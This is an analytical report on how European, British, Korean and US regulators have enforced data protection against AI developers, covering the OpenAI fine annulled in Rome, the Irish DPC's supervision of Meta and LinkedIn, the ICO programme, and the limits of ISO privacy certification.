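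The two sides also disagreed about when a company must start complying. OpenAI said ChatGPT was a free research preview that had unexpectedly become a consumer service, and argued that the GDPR applied only once Europeans began using it as one. The Garante answered that the law protects a fundamental right and applies before processing starts, regardless of the product's later success. It treated OpenAI's belief that success had triggered the duty as evidence of negligence. The Garante is more convincing than OpenAI about the months after launch, because anyone in Italy could use ChatGPT from the first day, and 1.8 million people a month were doing so by March 2023. Its position is less certain for the earlier training, when OpenAI had no product in Europe.

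The fine was 1.58% of OpenAI's 2023 worldwide turnover of about €948 million. The maximum for the most serious breaches is 4%, which would have been about €38 million. The Garante reduced the fine because of the new notices, the age gate and the limits on personal data in training that OpenAI introduced after the ban, but the decision doesn't disclose by how much. OpenAI could have closed the case by paying half the fine within sixty days, but it appealed.

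The fine did not cover accuracy. ChatGPT still made false statements about people, and the Garante regarded this as a continuing breach, so it sent that part of the file to Ireland. No authority has ruled on accuracy, which depends more on the model itself than any other issue in the case does.

### How the lead authority rule ended the case

Under the GDPR, a company normally answers to the authority in the country of its main or only EU establishment for processing that affects people across borders. This lead authority consults the others and then decides. A company with no EU establishment has no lead authority, and any national regulator can act against it.

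During the investigation, OpenAI went from having no recognised EU establishment to having one. It incorporated an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the bug, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) recognised the subsidiary as its EU establishment on 15 February 2024. The Garante had opened its formal proceedings 20 days before that recognition. The Garante reasoned that it kept jurisdiction over breaches that had ended by February and had to refer only continuing ones to the DPC.

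OpenAI's appeal automatically suspended the order to run a new campaign. In March 2025, the Court of Rome also suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI provide a bank or insurance guarantee for the full amount, which the company did in May. On 18 March 2026, the court annulled the whole decision against OpenAI.

The Tribunale di Roma (2026) considered only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal. It relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion that a pending case moves to the new lead authority if a company sets up in the EU before a final decision. The EDPB wrote that the problem "mainly" concerned continuing breaches. The Garante took this to mean that finished breaches were different, but the judge read "mainly" as showing that the EDPB had not excluded them. The judge added that an authority's power to act should not depend on first deciding what kind of breach had occurred, and noted that other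 national authorities had sent their OpenAI files to Ireland. Because the question was new, each side paid its own costs.

The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, expects the Irish authority to take up the original allegations. Christakis and Monga's *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026) doubts that it can, because a lead authority gets its power from the company's establishment in its country, and OpenAI had none when it launched ChatGPT. On this view, the judgment stops the Italian authority from acting on the allegations and leaves no other regulator able to do so.

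OpenAI had 72 hours to report the data breach, and that period ended before its Irish subsidiary existed. The company notified the DPC in time, on 23 March 2023, but the DPC was not yet its lead authority. The judge held that Italy should have transferred the case to Ireland. This assumes that Ireland could act on it, but the judge never examined whether Ireland has power over conduct that ended before February 2024. Christakis and Monga would like the EU's Court of Justice to settle this question.

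When PPC Land reported on the judgment in June 2026, the Garante could still appeal to Italy's Court of Cassation. Digital Policy Alert's timeline of the case, *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine*, lists no appeal after the annulment. The DPC also appears to have issued no decision on ChatGPT's launch. Its most recent statement on AI, *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), concerns talks with technology companies about newer products and training.

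If other courts follow the Rome court, a foreign company can launch without an EU office, wait until several regulators are investigating it, and then set up in the country it prefers. Christakis and Monga give the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot company that about a dozen European authorities are investigating separately because it has no EU establishment. If DeepSeek acquired one a month before the first fine, every pending case would have to move.

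However, national authorities can still act quickly under the judgment. The judge listed Article 66 of the GDPR among the exceptions, which lets any national authority take provisional measures in an emergency even when another country is in the lead. These measures are temporary, as was the 2023 ban that led to changes in ChatGPT within a month. The lead authority rule therefore mainly weakens slower enforcement, and authorities largely keep their power to take quick action of this kind.

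### Grok and the Irish High Court

X, the social network, trained its chatbot Grok on Europeans' public posts. X's main EU establishment is in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) was clearly the lead authority. In August 2024 the DPC asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order to stop the training. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, this was the first time a lead authority had used this power over AI. Two months earlier, the DPC had persuaded Meta to pause similar plans without going to court.

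Within days, X agreed to suspend its use of the posts, and in September it made the commitment permanent, which ended the case. This was a technical change because it removed data from further training, but it covered only European users' posts that X had processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024. Outsiders could not check whether any version of Grok had already been trained on those posts.

It also left the general question open. In April 2025 the DPC opened an inquiry into X's use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok, so X's "permanent" commitment had evidently not kept all such posts out of training.

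### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

In January 2025 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked DeepSeek what data it collected and on what legal basis. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the ban was still in force in March 2026. The Garante could not identify anything DeepSeek had changed. DeepSeek also publishes the weights of its models, so Italians can run them on their own machines or on other companies' servers, and the ban does not affect the data used to train them.

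In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in February 2025 at the privacy regulator's request, though people who already had the app could keep using it. The regulator found that DeepSeek had not told users it was sending what they typed to a ByteDance group company in China. DeepSeek stopped these transfers in April, published a privacy policy in Korean and let users opt out of training. The app returned to Korean app stores at the end of that month.

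The Korean case led to changes at all three levels. A regulator can check one of them, the end of the data transfers, by recording the app's traffic. It is unclear how much these changes affected users outside Korea. The ban alone may not explain them, because Italy's regulator restricted the same app in the same winter, but the company cooperated only with Korea's.

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs from the web to build a face-recognition service, which it sells mainly to police. Authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. They also ordered it to stop collecting images of people in their countries and to delete the ones it had.

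Clearview argued that it had no European customers and that the GDPR did not cover it. In 2023 the French authority added a €5.2 million penalty because the company had sent no proof that it had obeyed the first decision. In Britain, a tribunal overturned a £7.5 million fine, ruling that the regulator had no power over the company, but a higher tribunal reversed that ruling in 2025.

The fines against Clearview are among the largest that European authorities have imposed for scraping, but they seem to have had the least effect. The company has no office in Europe that authorities could search, no bank account there that they could seize, and little European revenue to lose. People in France can't tell whether it has deleted their facial data.

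### Two fines that complicate the "zero survivors" claim

A Cross-Border Data Forum commentary published the day after the Rome judgment summed up the record on generative AI in its subtitle, "One Fine, Zero Survivors". The text makes the narrower claim that Italy's decision was the only final one on the period when generative AI reached the public. Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states had also investigated ChatGPT, but none had published a decision on its launch.

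This is correct about ChatGPT, but not about generative AI as a whole, because it leaves out Replika, a chatbot that acts as a friend or romantic partner. In February 2023, weeks before the ChatGPT ban, the Garante ordered Replika's American developer, Luka, to stop processing Italians' data. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million because, at the time of the order, the company had no valid legal basis for the processing, an inadequate privacy policy and no age checks. The order came within months of ChatGPT's launch, so even the narrower claim holds only if "generative AI" means ChatGPT.

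By the time of the fine, two years of enforcement had led Luka to add an age check at sign-up, but the Garante still found faults in it. The authority was only starting to look at how Luka used data, through a separate investigation into how the company trained the model.

The second case came after the commentary. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*, a news agency story of 9 July 2026, reports a fine of €158,000 against Character Technologies, the American company behind Character.AI, where users, including minors, create virtual characters and chat with them. The Garante found gaps in the privacy notice, in the protection of minors and in age checks. It also found that the company was late in completing its impact assessment and appointing an EU representative.

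"Too late" implies that the company had done both by the end, so the investigation probably led to some changes in its documents and procedures. The largest known change to the product had a different cause. In late 2025, after American families had sued over harm to teenagers, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, a change that applied well beyond Italy.

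A court could still annul either fine, and the second is very small. But both fit the pattern of the Rome judgment. Only companies without an EU establishment need to appoint an EU representative, so Character.AI had no such establishment and therefore no lead authority that could have taken the case from Italy. The same was true of Luka. After the Rome judgment, Italy can most safely fine AI companies that have not opened an office in Dublin because they are too small or have too little interest in Europe.

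### American orders to delete models

No European authority ordered a chatbot maker to delete a model in any of these cases, but the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has required companies to delete models several times.

The first well-known AI case was against Everalbum, a photo storage company that settled with the FTC in 2021. According to the FTC, it had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The settlement required it to delete those photos and the face-recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' pictures. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and delete algorithms built with data its weight-loss app had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance, and similar terms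 over photographs it had used to look for shoplifters.

Deleting a model takes away what a company gained by breaking the law, which a fine may not do. It also affects users in every country, because there is usually only one model to delete. The weak point is verification. The Everalbum and WW orders required each company to swear to the FTC, under penalty of perjury, that it had carried out the deletion. This makes lying risky but does little to prevent honest mistakes. In Horstmann and colleagues' laboratory experiment, most developers left a deleted user's data in the backups. An executive whose engineers made the same mistake could swear in good faith that a model was gone.

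These models also did narrow jobs, and each company had built them largely from its own customers' data. The unlawful part of a general language model's training data may be small, which makes deleting the whole model harder to justify as proportionate. If the developer has published the weights, it can no longer delete the model completely, since anyone may have kept a copy. Regulators are therefore least likely to order deletion of the models that contain the most personal data.

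### Is a fine worth avoiding?

Suppose an AI company with a worldwide turnover of €1 billion is about to launch in Europe. Its lawyers want three more months to assess the training data and filter it properly. Europe will bring in a fifth of turnover, and 40% of those sales will be profit. All the company's figures are invented. The delay would cost:

€1 billion × 0.20 × 0.40 × 3/12 = €20 million

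The highest possible fine is 4% of turnover, or €40 million. Launching now risks a fine only if a regulator imposes one and it survives in court. If the chance of the first is 25% and the chance of the second 60%, the chance of a final fine is 15%:

€40 million × 0.15 = €6 million

A company that cared only about money would launch now and be €14 million better off on average. It would wait only if the chance of a final fine at the ceiling were above 50% (20 ÷ 40). A company ten times as large would face the same threshold, because the gain from launching and the maximum fine both rise in proportion to turnover. If the regulator fined the company 1.58% of turnover, the rate OpenAI faced, it would owe €15.8 million, and launching would be profitable even if the fine were certain.

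If the company grows, the expected fine can exceed the cost of waiting. Authorities calculate the maximum fine from turnover in the year before their decision, which may come long after the breach. If the company's turnover had quadrupled by then, the maximum would be €160 million and the expected fine €24 million. But this assumes the regulator imposes the maximum. At 1.58% of turnover, the expected fine would still be only about €9.5 million.

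What is the real chance of a final fine? PPC Land gives three figures, each of which needs care:

- **1.3% of GDPR cases** led to a fine between 2018 and 2023. This includes great numbers of minor complaints, so the chance for a famous chatbot must be much higher.
- **Nearly 40% of the value of all GDPR fines**, about €2.8 billion of €7.1 billion, has been annulled in court or is under challenge. Regulators may still win many of those cases.
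- **0.6% of the fines that Ireland has imposed on large companies** had been collected, according to the campaign group noyb. Appeals explain much of the gap, and a late payment is still a payment.

Recent court rulings have both hurt and helped regulators. In the same month as the Rome judgment, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine against Amazon. The court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law but held that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality. NT+ Diritto's *Sanzioni privacy, il termine di 120 giorni inizia dalla piena conoscenza* (2026) reports that Italy's Court of Cassation has ruled that the 120-day limit for bringing privacy charges starts only when the authority has completed its investigation, which makes it harder to overturn a fine for lateness.

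The example assumes that complying takes three months, but OpenAI met the Garante's first seven conditions in 17 days, because most of them required notices and forms. Even a small risk of a fine should be enough to prompt changes this quick, so OpenAI's failure to make them before launch is better explained by inattention than by calculation. OpenAI's defence that nobody expected ChatGPT to become a major product supports this explanation. The example's arithmetic matters more for filtering a training set or retraining a model, which would cause a substantial delay.

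It also helps explain why bans worked faster than fines. If Italy brings in 3% of the invented company's turnover at the same profit margin, a month's ban there costs:

€1 billion × 0.03 × 0.40 × 1/12 = €1 million

This is less than the €6 million expected fine, yet OpenAI changed its product within weeks of a ban and fought the fine for more than a year. One reason is that a ban ends when the company complies, so the company loses less money if it complies sooner. A fine punishes past conduct, and complying afterwards may reduce it, as it did for OpenAI, but cannot cancel it. The other reason is that a ban in one country can lead to bans in others. Authorities across Europe opened investigations into ChatGPT that spring, and losing the whole EU would cost the invented company about €6.7 million a month.

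The other cases fit this account reasonably well. X backed down when faced with a court order covering the whole EU, before anyone had proposed a fine. DeepSeek made changes to get back into South Korea's app stores. Clearview had no European sales to lose and ignored both the fines and the orders. DeepSeek's conduct in Italy fits less well, because it lost users there and still refused to engage. It may have judged the Italian market too small, or feared that accepting one European regulator's authority would mean answering to a dozen others.

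## What AI companies changed under regulators' supervision

Bans and fines usually come after a company has launched a product. Supervision can start earlier, when a company shows regulators a planned product and they comment on it without opening a formal case. Changing a plan at this stage is much easier than removing people's data from a finished model. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has the most experience of supervising AI, because it is the lead authority for the many large technology companies that have their EU headquarters in Ireland. But most of the evidence on whether supervision works comes from the regulators themselves.

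### How a product goes through supervision

In February 2025 OpenAI told the Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it planned to launch ChatGPT Agent in the EU. The product carries out tasks for a user, such as comparing flight prices or booking a restaurant table. According to the DPC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the regulator read OpenAI's impact assessment and other documents, then asked for a demonstration of the system behind the product to see the safeguards that OpenAI had described in writing. It found that OpenAI needed to tell users more. OpenAI revised a help page, linked to it from the introductory screens, and added a warning that users should monitor an agent with so much authority to act for them. The product launched in July.

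The DPC lists only changes to texts in this case. The demonstration is still notable because half of the privacy experts whom Horstmann, Domiks and colleagues interviewed described no process for verifying that developers had followed instructions.

*Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a report by Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) on its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025, calls the arrangement a "quasi-regulatory sandbox". In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator advises selected organisations while they develop a product. Data protection authorities in Britain, Norway and France run formal ones. The Irish version is voluntary and usually ends in recommendations. If a company ignores them, the DPC can ask it to pause, open an inquiry or go to court, as it did over Grok.

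"Voluntary" needs some qualification. In 2025 the DPC's supervisors had 352 engagements that directly concerned multinational technology companies. The DPC initiated 200 of these and the companies initiated 152. A company may be free to turn down the DPC's approach, but it would be refusing an authority that can fine it.

### What the supervisors mostly ask for

The Data Protection Commission (2026) counts about 180 AI products and services that it supervised between 2021 and 2025. They include large language models, facial recognition, age checks and the recommender systems that choose what users see. Generative AI takes up much of the recent work. Linkomies, in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*, quotes figures from Cathal Ryan, a deputy commissioner. AI accounts for 25% of the DPC's engagement with companies, and generative AI for 79% of that share:

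0.25 × 0.79 ≈ 0.20

So about a fifth of the supervisors' dealings with companies now concern generative AI.

Transparency was an issue in 72% of what *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026) calls the supervisors' decisions, which are mostly recommendations. The DPC objected to notices that were hard to find, or that companies had attached to features people don't use. Some companies thought they had good reasons to say little. For example, the maker of a fraud detector may worry that criminals will evade it once they know how it works. The DPC also told companies that explaining the processing afterwards does not make up for failing to explain it beforehand.

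A regulator can check a notice far more easily than a filter, so a high share for transparency does not necessarily mean that AI companies handle data well but explain it badly.

By mid-2025 the Data Protection Commission (DPC) had made 97 recommendations for improvements before processing began, to companies including Google, Apple, Microsoft, TikTok and Pinterest. The figure comes from the DPC's *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2025 Entry Form* (2025), in which it nominated its AI work for an international prize. The entry says that "numerous companies" made improvements, but not how many of the 97 recommendations they followed.

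### Meta's plan to train on public posts

In 2024 Meta planned to train its language model on European adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Its legal basis was "legitimate interests", so it would use people's posts unless they objected. In June the Austrian privacy group noyb filed complaints in eleven European countries, arguing that Meta should ask for consent first. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked Meta to delay the training, and Meta paused the plan that month.

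The DPC used the pause to ask the EDPB for a common European position, which became Opinion 28/2024. In its award entry, the DPC says companies then knew that its advice reflected an approach all the EU authorities had agreed on. Meta sent updated documents in February 2025, and the DPC reviewed them and made further recommendations.

Most of the changes affected how people learned about the training and how they could refuse. Meta notified all users in 2024 and again in 2025, and gave them a longer notice period. It made the objection form easier to use and made sure it worked inside the apps and in every European country. It also told users how to switch all their published posts from public to private, which keeps those posts out of the training data.

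The Data Protection Commission reports that Meta also "updated" its measures for removing identifying details, filtering datasets and filtering the model's answers. That description is too vague to show how large the change was. Meta may have added a filter for medical details, or slightly improved one it already had. In any case, filtering the answers doesn't change the model itself.

Meta has to exclude the posts of anyone who submits the objection form in time, so the form's effect on the training data depends on how many people object. Campaigners had good reason to be sceptical, because an opt-out leaves the work to the user. It also works badly for people who appear in somebody else's posts. If a friend writes publicly on Facebook that the woman from the forum has multiple sclerosis, a notification to Facebook users reaches the friend, but it reaches the woman only if she has an account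 too.

Shortly before Meta was due to start training, the German consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to block it. The court refused on 23 May 2025. After a preliminary review, the judges accepted that Meta could rely on legitimate interests. They noted that their assessment matched that of the Irish regulator, which had taken no action against the plan. Meta began training four days after the ruling.

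The DPC, however, says it "has not approved or found compliant" Meta's training. It required Meta to report on how well the safeguards work after completing a training run with European data. The DPC is still legally free to act later, but its decision not to intervene helped Meta in court almost as much as an approval would have.

The pause itself had the clearest effect on data. If Meta kept to it, Europeans' posts stayed out of its models for about eleven months, while Meta had no such obligation towards Americans. The effect was mostly temporary, because the old posts were still on the platforms when the pause ended. It lasted for people who used the extra time to object, delete posts or make them private.

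### LinkedIn's smaller training set

LinkedIn's case is better evidence that supervision can change training data. In March 2025, LinkedIn told the DPC that it planned to train its own generative models on European members' data from early November. The DPC raised concerns about transparency, data minimisation, sensitive data and members under 18.

LinkedIn then reduced the kinds of personal data it would use to train AI and the period from which it would take them. It strengthened the measures that keep under-18s' data out of training, and added filters to avoid sensitive information on certain pages and groups, including trade union content. It also gave members clearer notices about the training and their right to opt out.

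These changes go further than the Garante's conditions for ChatGPT, which did not require changes to the training data. The DPC says it has not approved LinkedIn's training either, but it considers further intervention unnecessary for now. It required LinkedIn to report on the safeguards within five months of starting the training.

LinkedIn had an advantage over a company that scrapes the web because it runs the site and knows which pages belong to trade unions and what age its members have given. A filter that excludes a whole group is reliable for that group, but it would miss a member who mentions an illness in an ordinary post about returning to work.

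The DPC's annual report describes five AI products in some detail:

| Product | Changes to the data or the model's output | Changes to notices and forms |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, training on public posts | Pause of about eleven months; updated removal of identifying details, dataset filters and answer filters | Notifications to all users, longer notice, easier objection form |
| LinkedIn, training on members' data | Fewer kinds of data from a shorter period; filters for some sensitive pages and groups; stronger exclusion of under-18s | Clearer notices about training and opting out |
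| OpenAI, ChatGPT Agent | None listed | Revised help page, link and warning on the introductory screens |
| Etsy, customer support chatbot | None listed | Link to a help article in the chatbot's greeting; retention periods in the privacy policy |
| Meta, face recognition to detect scam advertisements using celebrities' images | None listed | Clearer information on which photos Meta uses and how long it keeps them |

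Only the two companies that brought the DPC plans to train on users' posts changed their data. The other three products raised fewer questions about training data. Etsy's chatbot, for example, was trained on help articles and other customer service material, and Meta's face recognition covered only public figures who had agreed to it. The "none listed" entries are therefore partly due to the kinds of products involved. Still, none of the five cases involved a change to text scraped from the open web, which would include the forum post.

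### AI agents and private messages

On 4 December 2026 the Data Protection Commission announced the results of several weeks of talks about AI agents. A user can connect an agent to an email or messaging account to find an address or draft a reply. The agent may then read messages from people who don't know it exists. If the woman from the forum emails a friend who has connected an agent to their inbox, and she mentions her treatment, the agent's developer may receive her medical details without any contact with her.

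Several companies had planned to train models on data that their agents or other personalised tools extracted from private messages. After the talks, they gave the DPC clear commitments not to do so. Several also committed not to train on sensitive data, such as health information, but talks on that subject are continuing.

This may be the most important change in the Irish record. It concerns the data themselves, came before training, and protects people who could not have opted out because they did not know there was anything to opt out of. The DPC was also much firmer than it had been with Meta and LinkedIn, declaring that training on private communications does not comply with the GDPR. That gives the DPC a clear basis for acting against any company that breaks its promise.

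The commitments cover only training, though, so an agent can still read the messages to do its job. The DPC also did not name the companies, so a user can't tell whether the maker of a particular agent has made a commitment, and a journalist who finds a suspicious clause in a company's terms can't check it against one. It is too early to know whether the companies will keep their commitments.

### Britain's ten developers

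*ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), set up a programme in 2025 to supervise developers of foundation models, the general models on which many AI products depend. The ICO chose 11 companies based on their UK market share, their use of riskier training data and the danger that they would break the rules. Choosing companies this way is a better basis for judging the industry than waiting for volunteers, since a careless company is unlikely to volunteer.

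In October 2026 the ICO announced that 10 of the 11 companies had changed their practices or promised to: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The ICO had paused its supervision of the eleventh, xAI, after opening a formal investigation into Grok.

The total of ten out of 11 combines finished changes with promises, and large changes with small ones. DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) lists clearer information, better ways for people to exercise their rights and tougher assessments of safeguards. The examples in Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* are changes to documents. Anthropic updated its privacy policy for non-users to explain why it processes personal data at each stage of developing a model. Apple said it would add details of its purposes, safety measures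 and exclusion filters to its privacy documents and its legitimate interests assessment. These additions would give the regulator more detail about Apple's filters but wouldn't necessarily change what the filters remove.

DeepSeek is a surprising company to find on the list, because it told the Garante that European law did not apply to it. Yet it made or promised changes in Britain, and the DPC says it has supervised DeepSeek's AI. Companies may find it easier to talk to a regulator that offers advice than to one that threatens a ban, although DeepSeek cooperated in South Korea while its app was unavailable for download there.

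The ICO also acknowledged, unusually, that current training practices present "technical challenges" for complying with data protection law and with data protection by design, and it is raising the matter with the government. Sensitive data is one reason. Jameson points out in *Mind the gap* that none of the exceptions in Article 9 fits model training neatly, although any broad collection of text is likely to include sensitive data. Under the EDPB's draft, whether incidental collection is tolerated depends partly on how hard it was to know beforehand whether the data would turn up. A company that scrapes millions of unfamiliar websites can more easily argue that this was hard to know than LinkedIn could about its own trade union pages.

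If the regulator itself doubts that current methods can fully comply, better documents can't make them compliant. Until legislators decide what to do about the law, supervision can reduce the harm, but it also lets the same training continue.

### Judging results that outsiders can't see

The regulators have a stake in these results. The DPC entered its AI supervision for a prize in the innovation category and offered it as a "blueprint" for other authorities. In *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (2026), the ICO writes that an estimated 18 million people in Britain use AI and will benefit from changes it obtained from Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta. That estimate covers everyone in Britain who uses AI, and many of them may never use a product that changed. The page gives few details of the changes.

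Companies also supply much of the evidence on whether the safeguards work. The DPC received Meta's report on its face recognition in August 2025 and later shared it with other European authorities. The only finding the DPC has made public is Meta's statement that several celebrities and their teams were pleased.

More specific reporting is possible. The DPC commented on a proposed Irish consumer protection code that would have let firms keep data for six years about people who had asked for an insurance quote or applied for a mortgage online but never became customers. The final code allows 12 months. For LinkedIn, the DPC reports only a "reduction in the scope" of the data, so readers can't tell whether the company dropped one year of posts or ten.

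It is also hard to know what the companies would have done without supervision. LinkedIn narrowed its plan after the DPC objected, which is fairly good evidence of influence. But a company that expects objections might start with a broader plan than it needs so that it has something to concede, in which case the change would overstate the DPC's influence. The regulator's figures can also understate that influence, since they leave out ideas that company lawyers drop because they know the DPC will reject them.

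### Early influence and the charge of closeness

The best argument for supervision is that it can change what a company does before training begins. Even an imperfect change at that stage may protect people more than a perfect decision years later. LinkedIn narrowed its dataset before training, within eight months of first contacting the DPC. Italy's fine against OpenAI took more than a year and a half, and a court overturned it. A company that receives only a recommendation also has no fine to appeal.

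Critics can argue that a regulator that spends years advising companies may start to see problems the way the companies do. The Data Protection Commission (2025) says one aim of its work is "to foster innovation". The companies it supervises are also important employers in Ireland, and they can afford many more specialists than the commission, which has 295 staff and a budget of about €29 million for all its work.

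Simple capture by industry does not explain the record of Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). The DPC fined TikTok €530 million in 2025 and has imposed €4.04 billion in fines since May 2018, though it has collected very little of that. It also took X to court. The Irish state funds the DPC, which keeps none of the money from fines. Supervision probably works partly because companies know the DPC can fine them or take them to court if they refuse to cooperate.

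A more serious problem is that supervision can let companies go ahead without anyone deciding whether what they are doing is lawful. The DPC has to give reasons when it fines a company, and defend them if the company appeals, but it publishes no ruling on whether the processing is lawful when it makes recommendations and then lets a product launch. Meta and LinkedIn can train on Europeans' posts even though the DPC insists that it has approved neither company's training. A user who thinks the training is unlawful can still complain or sue, but has no decision to challenge and little information about the safeguards.

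The DPC could reduce this problem while keeping its talks with companies confidential. After a product launches, it could publish its recommendations and say which ones the company followed. It could also require companies to measure how well their filters work in a standard way. For example, LinkedIn or Meta could check a random sample of filtered posts, as Hong and colleagues did with CommonPool's blurred images, and report how many still contained health information without publishing the posts themselves.

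## Privacy standards, certification and assessments by large customers

Private auditors and large customers also check how AI developers handle personal data. Many developers pay an auditor to certify them against a published standard, partly because business customers ask for the certificate. Some customers test a product themselves before they buy it. A developer that fails these checks may lose sales, though auditors and customers can't fine it.

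### How a company gets a certificate

The best-known privacy and AI standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). They write the requirements but do not certify companies. A company that wants a certificate first chooses the scope, meaning the products and activities the certificate will cover. It then reviews the standard's controls, which are specific measures such as keeping a record of data transfers. In a "Statement of Applicability", it lists the controls it applies and explains why it leaves out the others.

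A certification body, which the company chooses and pays, then interviews staff and examines a sample of records. If it finds no serious gaps, it issues a certificate and returns for smaller "surveillance" audits until the certificate expires. For example, EY CertifyPoint (2024) issued Google an information security certificate that ran for three years and applied only to the services, assets and locations listed at the back.

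The auditor EY CertifyPoint (2025) warns on a Google Cloud certificate for hosting health data that its assessments are sample-based, that the certificate does not express "any form of assurance on the performance" of the company, and that it gives no immunity from legal obligations.

### Requirements for procedures and for data

ISO/IEC 27701 is a privacy management standard for any organisation responsible for personal data, whether as a controller, which decides why and how to use the data, or as a processor, which handles it on a customer's instructions (ISO, 2025). Since the second edition appeared in October 2025, companies can be certified without first holding a security certificate, though *Updated version of ISO/IEC 27701 standard released*, by the certification body DNV, notes that the requirements come from existing standards. *What's new in ISO 27701:2025*, by the compliance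 software company ISMS.online, counts 78 privacy controls and gives October 2028 as the deadline for moving to the new edition.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers the management of AI in general, including safety, fairness and privacy. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its Privacy Framework in 2020. It is a free list of outcomes that a company can use to plan its privacy work. NIST issues no certificate for the framework, but Tennessee's privacy law gives a company a defence if its written privacy programme reasonably conforms to it.

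| | Requirements about procedure | Requirements that reach the data or the model |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27701 | Record purposes and legal bases; assess privacy impacts; handle people's requests | Limit collection; delete or de-identify data no longer needed; dispose of temporary files |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Set an AI policy and roles; assess impacts on people; document where data came from | Make sure data meet the company's own quality criteria; test the system |
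| NIST Privacy Framework | Map data processing; assign responsibility; train staff | Be able to find and delete data; process data in ways that limit identification |

Even the requirements in the last column let the company set the important limits. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a developer to define good training data and then use data that fit the definition, so a developer whose criteria never mention health information can pass even if its dataset contains a lot of it. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* states that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". ISO/IEC 27701 is more specific about personal data, but a company still decides how much it needs and for how long.

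### Deleting a training set, from control to evidence

ISO/IEC 27701 requires a controller to delete personal data, or make it impossible to identify anyone from it, once the data is no longer needed for the stated purpose. Suppose a developer has a web crawl that includes the forum post about multiple sclerosis and wants a certificate that covers its training data. The details below are invented, but the steps are typical.

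1. The privacy team writes a retention rule. The developer will delete each raw crawl 24 months after it releases the model trained on it.
2. In the Statement of Applicability, the team marks the deletion control as applied and names the head of data engineering as its owner.
3. Engineers build a register of every dataset and its copies, including the filtered version, the files prepared for training and the backups. A scheduled program deletes each item on its due date and writes a log entry.
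4. The auditor reads the rule, picks 25 of the deletions due that year, and asks for the log entry for each. For a few of them, an engineer searches the storage system while the auditor watches.
5. If a dataset is still there, the auditor records a non-conformity. The developer must find the cause and fix it to keep its certificate.

This is more checking than most of the privacy experts in Horstmann and colleagues' interviews described. It could also catch the mistake that most developers made in the laboratory, because a backup missing from the register is something an auditor knows to look for. Sampling leaves room for luck, however. If 5% of the deletions had failed, the chance that a random sample of 25 contained none of the failures would be:

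0.95^25 ≈ 0.28

The purpose a developer states for keeping data matters more than the sample an auditor checks. If the developer writes that it keeps crawls "to develop and improve future models", the data will always count as necessary, and the auditor may have nothing to check. An auditor could question so broad a purpose, but GDPR authorities have struggled with the same wording even though they have legal powers that auditors lack.

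The control applies to files, so the auditor would see that the crawl had been deleted but would have no routine reason to test whether the model trained on it could still repeat the woman's post. European authorities disagree on whether model weights count as personal data, so a developer could leave them out of the register in good faith.

### Which developers hold which certificates

The scopes below come from OpenAI's *Security & privacy* and *Product compliance status* (2026), announcements and help pages from Anthropic (2025), Google Cloud and Microsoft, and Google's privacy certificate from EY CertifyPoint (2024).

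| Developer | Standard | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ISO/IEC 27701 | Products for organisations, including the API, Codex, and the versions of ChatGPT for enterprises, education and healthcare |
| Google | ISO/IEC 27701 | Listed Google Cloud services for enterprise customers, with Google as processor |
| OpenAI | ISO/IEC 42001 | Consumer and business products and models |
| Anthropic | ISO/IEC 42001 | The company's AI management system |
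| Google | ISO/IEC 42001 | Google Cloud, Workspace and the Gemini app |
| Microsoft | ISO/IEC 42001 | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat |

Microsoft also obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification for Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot. Anthropic lists ISO/IEC 27001 (information security), ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 (an American type of audit report) for its commercial products, but not ISO/IEC 27701.

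The privacy certificates cover what business customers put into a product. OpenAI's list of products within the scope of ISO/IEC 27701 leaves out the consumer version of ChatGPT, the version whose chats OpenAI trains on by default. Google's certificate covers it only as a processor, and a company that scrapes the web to train its own model is a controller. ISO/IEC 27701 has fairly specific rules on deletion, but neither company's certified scope mentions the collection of training text, such as the woman's post. OpenAI's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does cover its models, but that standard lets the company set its own criteria for data.

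The pattern probably reflects who asks for certificates. A hospital buying ChatGPT wants proof that OpenAI will protect its patients' records, and it can choose another supplier if it isn't satisfied. People whose posts were collected in a web crawl can't apply that pressure, because they aren't buying anything from the developer.

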